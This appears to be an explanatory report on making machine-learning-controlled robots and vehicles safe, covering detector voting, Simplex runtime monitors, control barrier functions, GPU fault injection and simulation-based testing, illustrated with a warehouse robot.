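*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, or 27% when all three programs came from the same model. No pair of models beat the best single model. The study did not include the largest models available, so newer ones may behave differently.

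### Different detectors on the same picture

The closest evidence for the warehouse robot comes from Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. They wanted to measure how well a group of detectors could perform before anyone had chosen a voting rule. For each picture $x$, they list the set $O(x)$, which contains every real object and every false detection made by any of the detectors. $E_i(x)$ is the part of that list that detector $i$ got wrong, either by missing a real object or by reporting a false one. Averaging over a set of pictures $S$ gives two measures, coverage and certainty:

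$$\mathrm{Cov} = 1-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\frac{|\bigcap_i E_i(x)|}{|O(x)|} \qquad \mathrm{Cer} = 1-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\frac{|\bigcup_i E_i(x)|}{|O(x)|}$$

Coverage is the share of items that at least one detector got right, and certainty is the share that all of them got right. Suppose a picture shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Coverage is then 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. The reliability of any voting rule lies between the two, since no rule can recover an object that every detector missed.

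Nagao and Machida took 2,000 pictures with each of five cameras mounted 30 cm apart on the front of a simulated car in Carla, a driving simulator. With the central camera, the network YOLOv8n got 80.6% of items right. Running the same network on all five cameras raised coverage to 90.3%. Adding one different network and using only the central camera raised it from 80.6% to 90.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the extra cameras, because the researchers scored them on the objects visible from the centre.

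They then tested every pair and every group of three from seven networks:

| Networks | Coverage | Certainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, close relatives | 85.5% | 76.8% |
| FCOS and SSD, the pair with the highest coverage | 92.9% | 67.8% |
| Three YOLO versions | 86.9% | 73.3% |
| RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD, the three with the highest coverage | 94.7% | 64.1% |

Two dissimilar networks covered more than three related ones. A rough calculation from the published figures also suggests that the networks' errors were not independent. The two YOLO networks in the first row had an average error rate of about 19%, so independent errors would have coincided on less than 4% of items, but both networks were wrong on 14.5%. FCOS and SSD had a similar average error rate but were both wrong on only 7.1%. Different designs removed much of the overlap, though it was still greater than independent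 errors would produce.

Despite their high coverage, the best groups of networks scored only slightly higher than the best single network on mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false detections. The best single network scored 0.588 and the best group of three scored 0.593. The highest score in the study was 0.609, from four networks with at least two having to agree. That is a small gain for running four networks on a robot whose detector already has to share a chip's time and memory. More sophisticated ways of combining detections might do better, but the study did not test them. Its pictures also came from a single simulated town.

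### Any, a majority or all

The robot can report a person when any one of its detectors finds one, when a majority do, or only when all of them do. The table shows the trade-off for three independent detectors that each miss a person in 1% of pictures and report a person who isn't there in another 1%. The robot takes 36,000 pictures an hour.

| Rule | People missed | False reports | False reports per hour |
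| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One detector | 1% | 1% | 360 |
| Any of three | 0.0001% | 2.97% | 1,069 |
| Majority | 0.03% | 0.03% | 11 |
| All three | 2.97% | 0.0001% | 1 in 28 hours |

The real differences would be smaller because detectors share errors, and a robot could require a detection to persist for several pictures before it brakes. The trade-off would still have the same direction. In Nagao and Machida's tests, requiring all three networks to agree gave the lowest score for each of the 35 groups.

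For a slow robot, missing a person is much worse than stopping needlessly, which favours stopping on any detection. But too many stops would make the robot useless, and its owner might turn the detector down. On a motorway, a needless emergency stop is itself dangerous. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025) reports Mobileye's claim that braking whenever any one of three sensors triggers it makes unnecessary braking three times as likely.

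*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that majority voting reduces both kinds of error, and describes a related arrangement in BMW's Personal Pilot L3, an automated driving system. The car normally drives using combined data from all its sensors. It also checks safety limits separately for each sensor channel, and switches to a safe fallback path if it finds violations in two or more channels.

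When there are more than two possible answers, a vote may produce no majority, as when three networks read a traffic sign as three different speed limits. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) instead add up the networks' confidence scores, giving more weight to networks whose typical mistakes are less dangerous. Misreading a limit of 20 as 70, for example, counts as worse than confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing. This method always produces an answer, but a network can be confidently wrong. The warehouse robot can do something simpler and slow down whenever its detectors disagree. Mobileye handles disagreements about steering by having one system check another's proposal, which is closer to pairing a model with a checker than to voting.

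### Different sensors

Different networks that use the same camera can all fail if the image doesn't contain enough information. A worker in a dark jacket may be almost invisible to the camera in a dim aisle, but lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, doesn't depend on the aisle's lighting. Radar can detect objects through fog or dust that obscures a camera's view.

Mobileye has taken this separation further than most, developing one driving system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, on separate fleets of test cars. Systems with different sensors can still make the same errors. If engineers trained both on data with few crouching people, for example, both could miss the same crouching worker. A designer would have to measure how often the two fail together, as Nagao and Machida did for networks.

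### Waymo's redundant computers

Waymo operates cars with no human driver to take over, so if a computer fails at speed, another must be able to drive. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes the onboard computer as two independent engines that normally share the work as one unit. If one develops a fault, the other takes over. In Waymo's general description of the system, the second computer has a narrower role. It brings the car to a safe stop after detecting that the main computer has failed.

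The car also has a second steering motor, with its own controller and power supply, and a full second braking system. Each critical driving system has independent power. Two units that track the car's motion check each other, and either can take over if the car detects a fault in the other. Separate collision-avoidance systems can slow or stop the car if the main system does not respond.

These backups cover the loss of a computer, a motor, a brake or a power supply. They offer less protection against a computer that keeps running but gives a wrong answer, because the car first has to notice the error. Waymo does not say whether its two engines run the same networks. If they do, switching from one to the other would not correct a missed pedestrian. The company relies on other measures for such errors, including different kinds of sensors, which its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million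 Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls indispensable. Waymo does not report there how often those sensors miss the same object.

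## How can a simple checker limit a complex model?

A vote cannot correct an error that most of the detectors share. Runtime assurance instead lets an unverified component act only while a simpler, verified monitor confirms that the result is safe. The monitor only has to check safety, not repeat the model's work. In the warehouse robot, this means confirming that the robot can stop before it hits something solid.

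The Simplex architecture is the best-known design of this kind. It combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

### Lui Sha's original idea

The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex in the 1990s so that factories and armed forces could replace control software while it was running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) explains why redundant computers made this difficult. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the system fails.

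Simplex avoids this problem because its controllers don't have to agree. Each can use its own method, as long as it keeps the machine within safe limits. To demonstrate this, the researchers had a computer balance an upright pole and invited the audience to add bugs to the control software as it ran. They report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

Sha explains the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with an example about sorting a list. Bubble sort is slow, but engineers can prove it correct. A faster program may be too complicated to prove correct. The computer runs the faster program but lets it only rearrange the items, not change, add or delete them. It then checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the faster program takes too long, the computer uses bubble sort instead.

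Motor commands are harder to check because there is often no single right answer. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might make the machine unstable and accept the rest, even if nobody can tell whether they are correct. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a simpler secondary one based on the 747's. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions the secondary controller can handle.

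This works only if faults in the complex component cannot corrupt or delay the simple one. Partitioning is meant to prevent such interference. The simple component must also keep working through every fault the designers planned for.

### Balancing a pendulum

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, from the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, applies Simplex to a neural network that balances a Furuta pendulum, a pole that pivots freely at the end of a horizontal arm. The controller has to keep the pole upright by using a motor to swing the arm. The researchers acknowledge that the task doesn't require a neural network, but the pole moves quickly enough to make it a good test of timing.

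The pendulum's state $x$ consists of the angles of the arm and the pole and how fast each is changing. The researchers trained the 769-parameter network in simulation. It runs under Linux in one partition, while the safe controller and the monitor run in another. The safe controller multiplies each of the four state values' deviations from the target by a fixed number and adds the results.

The monitor needs to know which states the safe controller can recover from. Nobody can write down that region exactly, so the researchers fitted an ellipsoid, a stretched four-dimensional ball, inside it:

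$$\mathcal{R} = \{x : x^{T}Px < 1\}$$

The matrix $P$ sets the ellipsoid's shape, and an optimisation program computed $P$ to maximise the ellipsoid's volume. The quantity $x^{T}Px$ is zero when the pole is perfectly balanced and reaches 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid.

The arithmetic is easier to follow without the arm. Let $\theta$ be the pole's lean in degrees and $\omega$ its speed in degrees per second, and suppose that

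$$x^{T}Px = 0.01\,\theta^2 + 0.002\,\theta\omega + 0.0004\,\omega^2$$

A pole that leans 6° and is falling further at 30° per second scores 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.08, so the safe controller takes over. If the pole has the same lean but is swinging back towards upright at the same speed, the middle term becomes negative, so the score is 0.36 and the network keeps control.

After a switch, the network regains control only when the score falls below 0.1. Because the score grows with the square of the deviation, the pole must first return to within about a third of the distance from balance to the edge. If the threshold for returning control were also 1, the two controllers could alternate rapidly at the edge. The researchers chose 0.1 by experiment.

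The monitor runs every 2 ms and the control task every 4 ms. Calculating the score takes less than 0.4 microseconds, but getting a command from the network takes much longer, because the safe partition has to send the state to Linux, wait for the network to calculate a command, and receive the result. In 10,000 measurements, this took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms. The slowest command arrived with only 24 microseconds of the 4 ms period left, and a longer test might well have found one that was late. The monitor therefore also checks that the network's commands are fresh, and a missed deadline can trigger a switch.

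In the test shown in the paper, someone pushed the pendulum hard and the network began to lose control of it. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which brought the pendulum back towards balance, and the network then resumed control.

### The missing prediction

The guarantee has a gap because the monitor checks only the pendulum's current state. Suppose the score is 0.97 when the network sends a bad command. The monitor accepts the state, and the command drives the motor until the next control cycle. By then the pole may have left both the ellipsoid and the larger true region, in which case the safe controller can no longer recover it.

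A full guarantee requires the monitor to predict the next state, $\hat{x}_{t+1}$, and to reject the command unless $\hat{x}_{t+1}^{T}P\hat{x}_{t+1} < 1$. This is essentially Sha's original rule. The prediction would also need to allow for errors in the pendulum model.

The researchers left this step out because computing time was tight and because the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true region, which leaves room for some overshoot. They say the problem never occurred in their experiments, but that designers should account for it. They also sampled the ellipsoid's edge in simulation, varying the pendulum's parameters by 5%, and found no state from which the safe controller failed to recover, though they note that sampling can't rule one out.

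### A rover in a corridor

The researchers' second machine was a small rover that drove itself along a 20-metre corridor course with two turns. Its network chose a speed and a turning rate from three lidar distances, measured straight ahead and 45° to either side. The monitor used the same distances to define three zones. It limited the rover to 1.5 m/s if an obstacle entered the outer zone and to 1 m/s if one entered the middle zone. If an obstacle entered the inner zone, the monitor stopped the rover until an operator acknowledged the stop.

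The researchers drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms lidar cycle. In a simulated cyberattack, they doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The zones slowed the rover in several places, and it finished the course without a safety stop.

This is weaker evidence than the pendulum's ellipsoid because the researchers set the zones by experiment and proved nothing about them. They also kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justified the small size partly by the network's normal speed limit of 1 m/s, so the protection at the sides partly depended on the component it was meant to guard against.

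### When the checker has to find the obstacle

The pendulum's monitor gets the state from simple angle sensors. The warehouse robot's monitor has to find the obstacle itself, and nobody could verify it if it used another neural network. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by giving the checker a simpler task. The paper reviews four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control that had public investigation reports. In three, the system had not detected the obstacle, and in the fourth it ignored a pedestrian whose classification kept changing.

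To avoid a collision, a car needs to know where obstacles are, but not what they are. It can safely underestimate their distance but not overestimate it. The checker in Perception Simplex therefore uses Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm with no learned component. At each angle, a lidar with a vertical stack of lasers measures a column of points. The algorithm works upwards from the ground and calculates the slope between neighbouring points. On a flat road the slope is near zero, and at the back of a truck it jumps towards 90°. Where the slope changes by more than 10°, the algorithm counts that point and every point above it as an obstacle.

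Because this is plain geometry, the researchers could work out what the algorithm is certain to detect. It always detects an obstacle at distance $x$ if the obstacle's height $y$ satisfies

$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. The checker compares its obstacles with the neural network's. If the network has missed one that the car could hit before it can stop, the checker brakes.

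The car must also be slow enough to stop within the distance $D$ at which detection is certain. If the computer takes up to $L$ seconds to react and the brakes slow the car at a rate $a$, the stopping distance is $vL + v^2/2a$. Setting this equal to $D$ gives the highest safe speed:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

Below this speed, the car never hits a stationary obstacle that the network has missed, if the obstacle is tall enough and the other assumptions hold. The researchers' simulated car had a limit of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. This limit and their braking rate and delay imply a $D$ of about 21 metres. The simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres, but the guarantee for the back of a car reached only about a fifth as far.

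A warehouse robot needs much less range. If it brakes at 1 m/s² and the checker takes 0.15 seconds, stopping from 1.5 m/s takes 1.35 metres. If dust reduced the guaranteed range to 0.8 metres, the speed limit would fall to 1.1 m/s.

The guarantee assumes that every lidar beam that hits something solid returns a signal, but very absorbent or transparent surfaces can prevent this. Using typical values, Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The algorithm also requires the lidar to detect some ground in front of the obstacle. For the roof-mounted lidar on Waymo's cars, this excludes obstacles closer than 6.7 metres, so sensors mounted lower have to cover that area. The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that group points and filter out noise.

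The researchers checked the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels. The remaining 10 were sightings of one vehicle that the algorithm had split in two. They concluded that the algorithm had missed nothing, though this conclusion depends partly on their own judgement of the labels.

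They also ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle. At starting speeds below the limit, the car with the checker did as well as an ideal car that braked from the first instant. Even the ideal car collided in some runs, because they began too close to the vehicle for any car to stop. Above the limit, the car with the checker had more collisions than the ideal car.

### Two-way communication

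Perception Simplex treats everything in view as if it were in the car's path, so it may brake for a vehicle parked in the next lane. In *Synergistic Simplex* (May 2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues tried to reduce this caution by passing information both ways between the model and the checker.

In one approach, the checker sends the planning software the reason it rejected a command, such as the position of a missed obstacle. The planner can then propose a new command, and the checker brakes only if that command fails too. A short theorem shows that the final command is always safe, because the car either executes a command that has passed the check or falls back on braking, the safe action.

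The theorem assumes that the check never approves an unsafe command. It also assumes that the car starts in a state where a safe action exists, and that taking that action always leads to another such state. Finally, the checker must be operating under the conditions for which its designers verified it.

The checker also uses some of the model's outputs. Safety engineers normally forbid this, because a fault in the model could then disable the check on it. The researchers draw the driving software as a network of functions, with an arrow wherever one function's faults can spread to another. The checker must not use anything that feeds the obstacle detector, since a single fault could then affect both the detector and the checker. The researchers also exclude functions that depend on the detector's output, because their analysis doesn't cover feedback loops. The checker may therefore use only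 functions with no path of arrows to or from the detector.

They treat lane detection as independent in this sense. The checker brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

The guarantee covers only the case in which obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. Suppose both fail. Let $f_1$ be the probability that the lane error makes the car's plan unsafe, $f_2$ the probability that the missed obstacle does, and $f_3$ the probability that the lane error misleads the checker. The risks are then:

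$$\begin{aligned}
\text{model alone:}\quad & f_1 + f_2 - f_1f_2\\
\text{Perception Simplex:}\quad & f_1\\
\text{Synergistic Simplex:}\quad & f_1 + f_2f_3 - f_1f_2f_3
\end{aligned}$$

The researchers call the increase in risk from Perception Simplex to Synergistic Simplex marginal, but whether it is depends on the values of $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$. With $f_1 = 0.2$, $f_2 = 0.9$ and $f_3 = 0.5$, the risk is 92% for the model alone, 20% with Perception Simplex and 56% with Synergistic Simplex.

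How often lane and obstacle detection fail together also matters. In the tests, a single neural network produced both from the same camera and lidar data. They can still count as independent under the paper's definition, because neither feeds the other, but an unfamiliar scene could easily confuse both. The researchers argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, and that assuming correct lane detection is like assuming working brakes. The comparison seems generous, since engineers can test brakes, unlike lane detection, against a complete specification.

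### What the tests found

The researchers used the driving simulator Carla to test the use of lane information. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the model's commands on an empty road and replayed them with a stationary obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times.

| | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle near the car's lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
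| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

No vehicle hit the obstacle near the lane, so Perception Simplex's stops there were unnecessary. If the two checkers were equally likely to complete a route, a gap as large as 1 completed route against 7 would appear only about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real even with so few runs. The ten runs without a collision are weaker evidence of safety. They can't rule out a collision rate of 25%, so the case for safety depends on the theorem.

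The model in Carla couldn't accept new constraints, so the researchers tested replanning in another simulator, nuPlan. With an obstacle in its lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs, or 74%. It succeeded when the planner began changing lanes before the car reached the zone where the checker brakes. The researchers have not yet tested both directions of communication in one system.

They assumed that all sensors worked, and the Carla tests took place in clear daylight with no other traffic. The most serious limitation for a warehouse is that the obstacles stood still. The guarantee also covers objects moving away, but not a person walking towards the robot. In the earlier example, the robot needs 1.65 seconds to stop from 1.5 m/s. A person approaching at the same speed covers almost 2.5 metres in that time, so the checker would have to detect the person 3.8 metres away instead of 1.35.

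### Correcting a command instead of switching

A control barrier function changes an unsafe command only as much as necessary. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. A filter then accepts only commands that satisfy

$$\dot{h}(x) \ge -\gamma\,h(x)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The closer the machine is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. Of the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the model requested.

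For the warehouse robot, let $h$ be the distance to a stationary obstacle minus a margin of 0.5 metres. Driving straight at the obstacle makes $\dot{h} = -v$, so the condition becomes $v \le \gamma h$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ per second, the robot can go at 1.5 m/s when it is 3.5 metres away, but only 0.5 m/s at 1.5 metres. If the network outputs 1.5 m/s at the shorter distance, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s and the robot keeps moving. The disadvantage is that the robot starts to slow down at 3.5 metres, whereas with emergency braking and the same margin it could continue at full speed until it was 1.85 metres away.

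Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, point out that the standard version of this guarantee requires full knowledge of the machine's state and a correct model of how it moves. A barrier function therefore doesn't help if the sensors have missed the obstacle. Zheng and colleagues suggest correcting individual commands where that is enough, and switching to the safe controller when the assumptions behind the corrections no longer hold.

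### Can designers replace the model freely?

If the safety argument depends only on the checker and the safe controller, designers should be able to install a new model without redoing the argument. This would be useful because companies update models far more often than they can recertify a whole machine. The sorting example has this property because the result is correct whatever the fast program does. Sha notes that even a human could take the program's place.

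According to Wan and colleagues, a simple checker can limit a complex model only if every command the model sends to the motors passes through the checker. The checker must permit no unsafe commands, and a certified fallback must be available when it rejects one.

Checking each command separately may not be enough. Suppose a statistical checker wrongly approves 5% of unsafe commands, and its errors are independent. If a model keeps proposing unsafe commands until one passes, the chance that one gets through within ten attempts is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Within 50 attempts, it is about 92%. A new model that retries more often could therefore make the robot more dangerous, even if the checker stays the same.

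The remedy is to work out the whole set of permitted commands without relying on the model's proposals. If the set has a probability of at most $\alpha_t$ of containing an unsafe command at step $t$, extra attempts don't increase the risk. Over a whole run,

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_t \alpha_t + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is the remaining risk in the fallback and the rest of the design. The model doesn't appear in this formula, so replacing it leaves the limit unchanged. The individual risks add up quickly, however. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, and with $\alpha_t$ at one in a million the limit is already 3.6% per hour. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend that the check itself be a fixed calculation, so that statistical error enters only through the estimate of the machine's state.

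Synergistic Simplex allows designers less of this freedom. Wan and colleagues show that a checker can safely use a model's suggestions to narrow the set of permitted commands. In Synergistic Simplex, however, the model's lane information widens that set by letting the car continue where Perception Simplex would brake. A new model with a worse lane detector could therefore weaken the checker, so designers would at least have to reassess lane detection.

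Zheng and colleagues more modestly expect designers to repeat only the parts of the safety argument that an update affects. They also warn that a threshold chosen through testing is not a formal guarantee. If engineers tuned a monitor to the old model's typical failures, they need to check that it still suits the new model.

### Is the checker too cautious?

The main objection to Simplex, which the evidence supports, is that a simple checker stops or slows the machine far more often than necessary. Perception Simplex completed only one in ten routes past an obstacle that was not in the way. The pendulum's ellipsoid leaves out many states from which the safe controller could recover, and the rover's designers shrank its side zones to avoid false stops.

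Engineers can prevent some needless stops. Lane information and replanning let cars finish many more runs, though only in simulation. Barrier functions can sometimes slow a vehicle instead of stopping it, and engineers can improve the verified controller so that it recovers from more states. Needless stops matter less for a slow warehouse robot than for a car on a motorway.

Some of the caution comes from the sensors, and no checker can remove it. Suppose the robot sees a dark patch ahead that could be a shadow or a crouching person. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the checker lets the robot drive on when it is a person, and $\beta$ the probability that it refuses when it is a shadow. Let $\delta$ measure how well the sensor data distinguish the two, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Wan and colleagues prove that

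$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

If $\delta$ is 0.3 and the designer accepts an $\alpha$ of no more than 0.001, the checker must stop the robot from driving through at least 69.9% of harmless shadows. A sensor with a $\delta$ of 0.95 could reduce this to 4.9%. Without such a sensor, the robot has to find a command that is safe in both cases, such as steering around the patch.

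## What can simulation show before a device is deployed?

A checker such as Perception Simplex protects the warehouse robot only while its designers' assumptions hold, such as that obstacles stand still and reflect the lidar's beams. Before the robot shares an aisle with people, the designers need to know what happens when an assumption fails. In simulation they can repeatedly make the chip fail, darken the aisle or put a person in the robot's path without hurting anyone.

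No single simulator can do all of this, because more detailed simulators run more slowly. Suppose the robot's chip runs at 1 GHz, or a billion clock cycles a second. A simulator that calculates the state of every logic gate might simulate 1,000 cycles a second, so it would take 11.6 days to simulate one second of driving. A simulator that calculates only the result of each instruction might simulate 100 million instructions a second and take about ten seconds. Engineers therefore use detailed simulators for small pieces of hardware over very short periods, and coarser ones for whole machines.

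### Breaking a simulated GPU

A gate-level model represents the logic gates in a chip and the wires between them. Engineers can introduce a fault into the model and compare the result with that of a fault-free run, a method called fault injection. This can show how a physical defect affects a calculation, which tests on a healthy chip cannot.

Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, did this at NVIDIA for a data-centre GPU. To keep the simulation manageable, they used a reduced model with two blocks of GPU cores. They wrote 63 small programs, each performing one kind of arithmetic in one number format, and saved the correct output of each.

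Next they chose a point in the circuit and fixed it permanently at 0 or 1. This "stuck-at" fault imitates a manufacturing defect or wear. They skipped faults that a program could not trigger, which for one typical program cut the candidates from 6,925 to 1,507. They ran the program again with the fault in place. Some faults had no effect on the output, some made the program hang, and some set off one of the chip's own error detectors. In the rest, the program finished normally but gave wrong results, which is called silent data corruption.

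The simulations took more than three million hours, or over 340 years on a single simulator. About 28,000 runs hung or raised an error, and 25,000 silently produced corrupted outputs, which together contained roughly 600 million wrong values.

| Wrong value | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Zero | 50.68% |
| An ordinary number with one or more flipped bits | 48.31% |
| Infinity or NaN ("not a number") | 1.01% |

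Most of the zeros came from faults in the control circuits, which assign work to the cores. According to the researchers, such a fault can cancel a calculation, so the output memory keeps the zeros it started with. A robot that reuses the same memory for every picture might instead keep the results from the previous picture, which would be harder to notice.

The percentages in the table are shares of wrong values, not of faults. A control fault often corrupted between 20% and 75% of a block's output, while a fault in an arithmetic circuit usually corrupted much less, so control faults have a large effect on the percentages.

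### Why single-bit flips mislead

Gate-level simulation is far too slow for a complete person detector. Engineers more often inject faults through software, by running the network on a working GPU and changing some of its numbers. Many tools flip one randomly chosen bit at a time.

In NVIDIA's results, single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the bit-flip values, and therefore less than 20% of all wrong values. In the gate-level simulations, the exponent bits were the least likely to flip and the lowest-order bits the most likely. By contrast, a random flip in a 32-bit floating-point number hits one of the eight exponent bits a quarter of the time, which can make the number enormous.

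The wrong values also came in patterns. The GPU processes data in groups of 32, and one defective circuit may handle every 16th or every 8th value. Suppose the robot's detector calculates 1,600 confidence scores for overlapping parts of the picture, several of which contain a crouching worker. If one flipped bit spoils one score, the detector can still find the worker from the others, but a control fault that turns half the scores into zeros could make it miss the worker completely.

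Single-bit tests could therefore make the network look more robust than it is and make the wrong safeguard look effective. A check for impossibly large numbers would catch many random exponent flips, but it would miss a confidence score wrongly set to zero, because zero is a normal score. A check for only NaN and infinity would have caught about 1% of the wrong values in NVIDIA's study.

The study covered only permanent faults. A single bit flip may be a reasonable model of a stray particle striking memory. Real defects can also be more complicated than a stuck wire, though Tung and colleagues argue that most would spread along the same paths and leave similar patterns. They propose that software tools draw their errors from the measured frequencies and spacings. Engineers could then run a full detector at normal speed with more realistic faults, but Tung and colleagues have not yet shown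 how much this changes the results.

### Running the real software

A virtual platform simulates a chip's processors and devices closely enough to run the robot's actual software, without simulating every gate. Engineers can crash Linux at a chosen instruction and check whether the watchdog stops the robot, or give the camera driver a wrong address and check whether the IOMMU blocks the access. After fixing the code, they can repeat the crash exactly.

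Virtual platforms are much weaker on timing. To run quickly, most leave out the detailed behaviour of caches and memory traffic. Such a platform would miss the slowdowns that *Ripple* measured and show the obstacle map arriving on time.

The next levels add a simulated world. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes software-in-the-loop testing as running the driving software in a simulated environment. For the warehouse robot, a computer would draw the aisle, the detector would process the picture, and the motor command would determine the next picture. Because the tests need no robot hardware, a company can run thousands of them in parallel. They can reveal planning mistakes and missed people, but they don't measure how quickly the robot's chip responds. Engineers should also test the simplified, lower-precision copy of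 the network that the robot will run.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the software on the real chip and feeds it simulated sensor data. This would expose a CPU that slows down under load, as Swami's did in the medical-device experiment. But the chip runs at its normal speed, so each simulated hour occupies a test rig for an hour. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a whole machine moves through an empty space while its software receives data from a partly or fully virtual environment.

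These tests are also useful after the device goes on sale. Mike Ellow, chief executive of Siemens Digital Industries Software, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Distributing Intelligence Inside Multi-Die Assemblies* that companies rely on virtual models or hardware-in-the-loop testing when they update a complex system.

All of these tests work best as a closed loop, in which the robot's actions change what it sees next. An alternative that takes fewer resources is to replay a recording and compare the robot's planned path with the recorded one. But even if the robot would have drifted towards a shelf, the next recorded picture still shows the view from the middle of the aisle, so small errors never build up. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared seven driving systems and found no correlation between their average distance from the recorded path and their closed-loop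 driving scores. Seven is a small sample, but earlier work had found the same.

### Ten devices and a million states

A simulated warehouse can include doors, lifts, forklifts and a second robot whose infrared light disturbs the first robot's camera. Each device may have its own simulator, and the simulators have to exchange information at agreed times. If they do so only every 100 ms, a robot can travel 15 cm before another device's simulator receives its new position.

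The number of combinations is a harder problem. Ten devices with four modes each, such as off, waiting, moving and faulty, have

$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

joint states. Testing each for one minute would take two years of simulated time, and this still ignores where the devices are and the order in which they change modes.

Pairwise coverage reduces the work by requiring only that the tests include every combination of modes for each pair of devices. There are 45 pairs with 16 combinations each, or 720 combinations, and each test covers 45 of them. A standard design covers all the pairs among five devices in 16 tests. In those tests, the designers can give each of the other five devices the same mode as a partner in the first group. They then add 12 tests to cover partners in different modes, with all of the first group in one mode and all of the second group in another. Together, the 28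 tests cover all 720 combinations.

Pairwise testing works well if most problems involve only two devices, but it can miss problems that require three. Any three devices have 64 combinations of modes, and 28 tests can cover at most 28 of them. If the infrared light causes trouble only when the second robot is scanning, the lamps are dimmed and a door is open, the tests will probably miss the problem.

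### Choosing scenarios

Engineers can write scenarios by hand, reconstruct them from recordings and accident reports, or systematically vary conditions such as lighting and speed. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST tested how well five networks recognised a stop sign in the Carla simulator (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026). They varied the weather, the height of the sun and partial obstructions. Poor light from fog or a low sun had the greatest effect, and the networks did even worse when bad weather and an obstruction were combined.

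Road conditions can also change how early the detector needs to recognise the sign. The researchers calculate that a car travelling at 48 km/h, with a one-second reaction time, needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet. A detector that first recognises the sign at 40 metres therefore leaves enough room to stop on a dry road but not on a wet one, even if rain doesn't make the sign harder to detect.

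A search program can find dangerous conditions faster than random testing. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated damaged or obstructed cameras and lidars on a car running Baidu's Apollo driving software. Their program, FADE, ran each scenario with and without the sensor fault to discard accidents that would have happened without it. It then altered the faults that brought the car closest to danger and tested the altered versions. With the same number of attempts, FADE found more safety violations than choosing faults at random.

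Tilting the lidar led to an average of 95 violations in a set of 100 scenarios, compared with 0.6 for tilting the camera. Apollo evidently relied on the lidar for distances and could not use the camera to correct them, so having two kinds of sensor gave less protection than a designer might have expected.

A search like this shows that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen, because it deliberately favours bad conditions. Rare-event sampling can estimate how often it will happen. Suppose a person steps out dangerously close to the robot on one trip in 10,000, and the robot hits them in 1% of those cases. Ordinary simulation would need about a million trips to produce one collision.

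The designers can instead make a person step out on half of all trips, which is 5,000 times too often, and then count each collision as 1/5,000 of one. In 1,000 trips they would expect about five collisions:

$$\frac{5}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{5{,}000} = 10^{-6}$$

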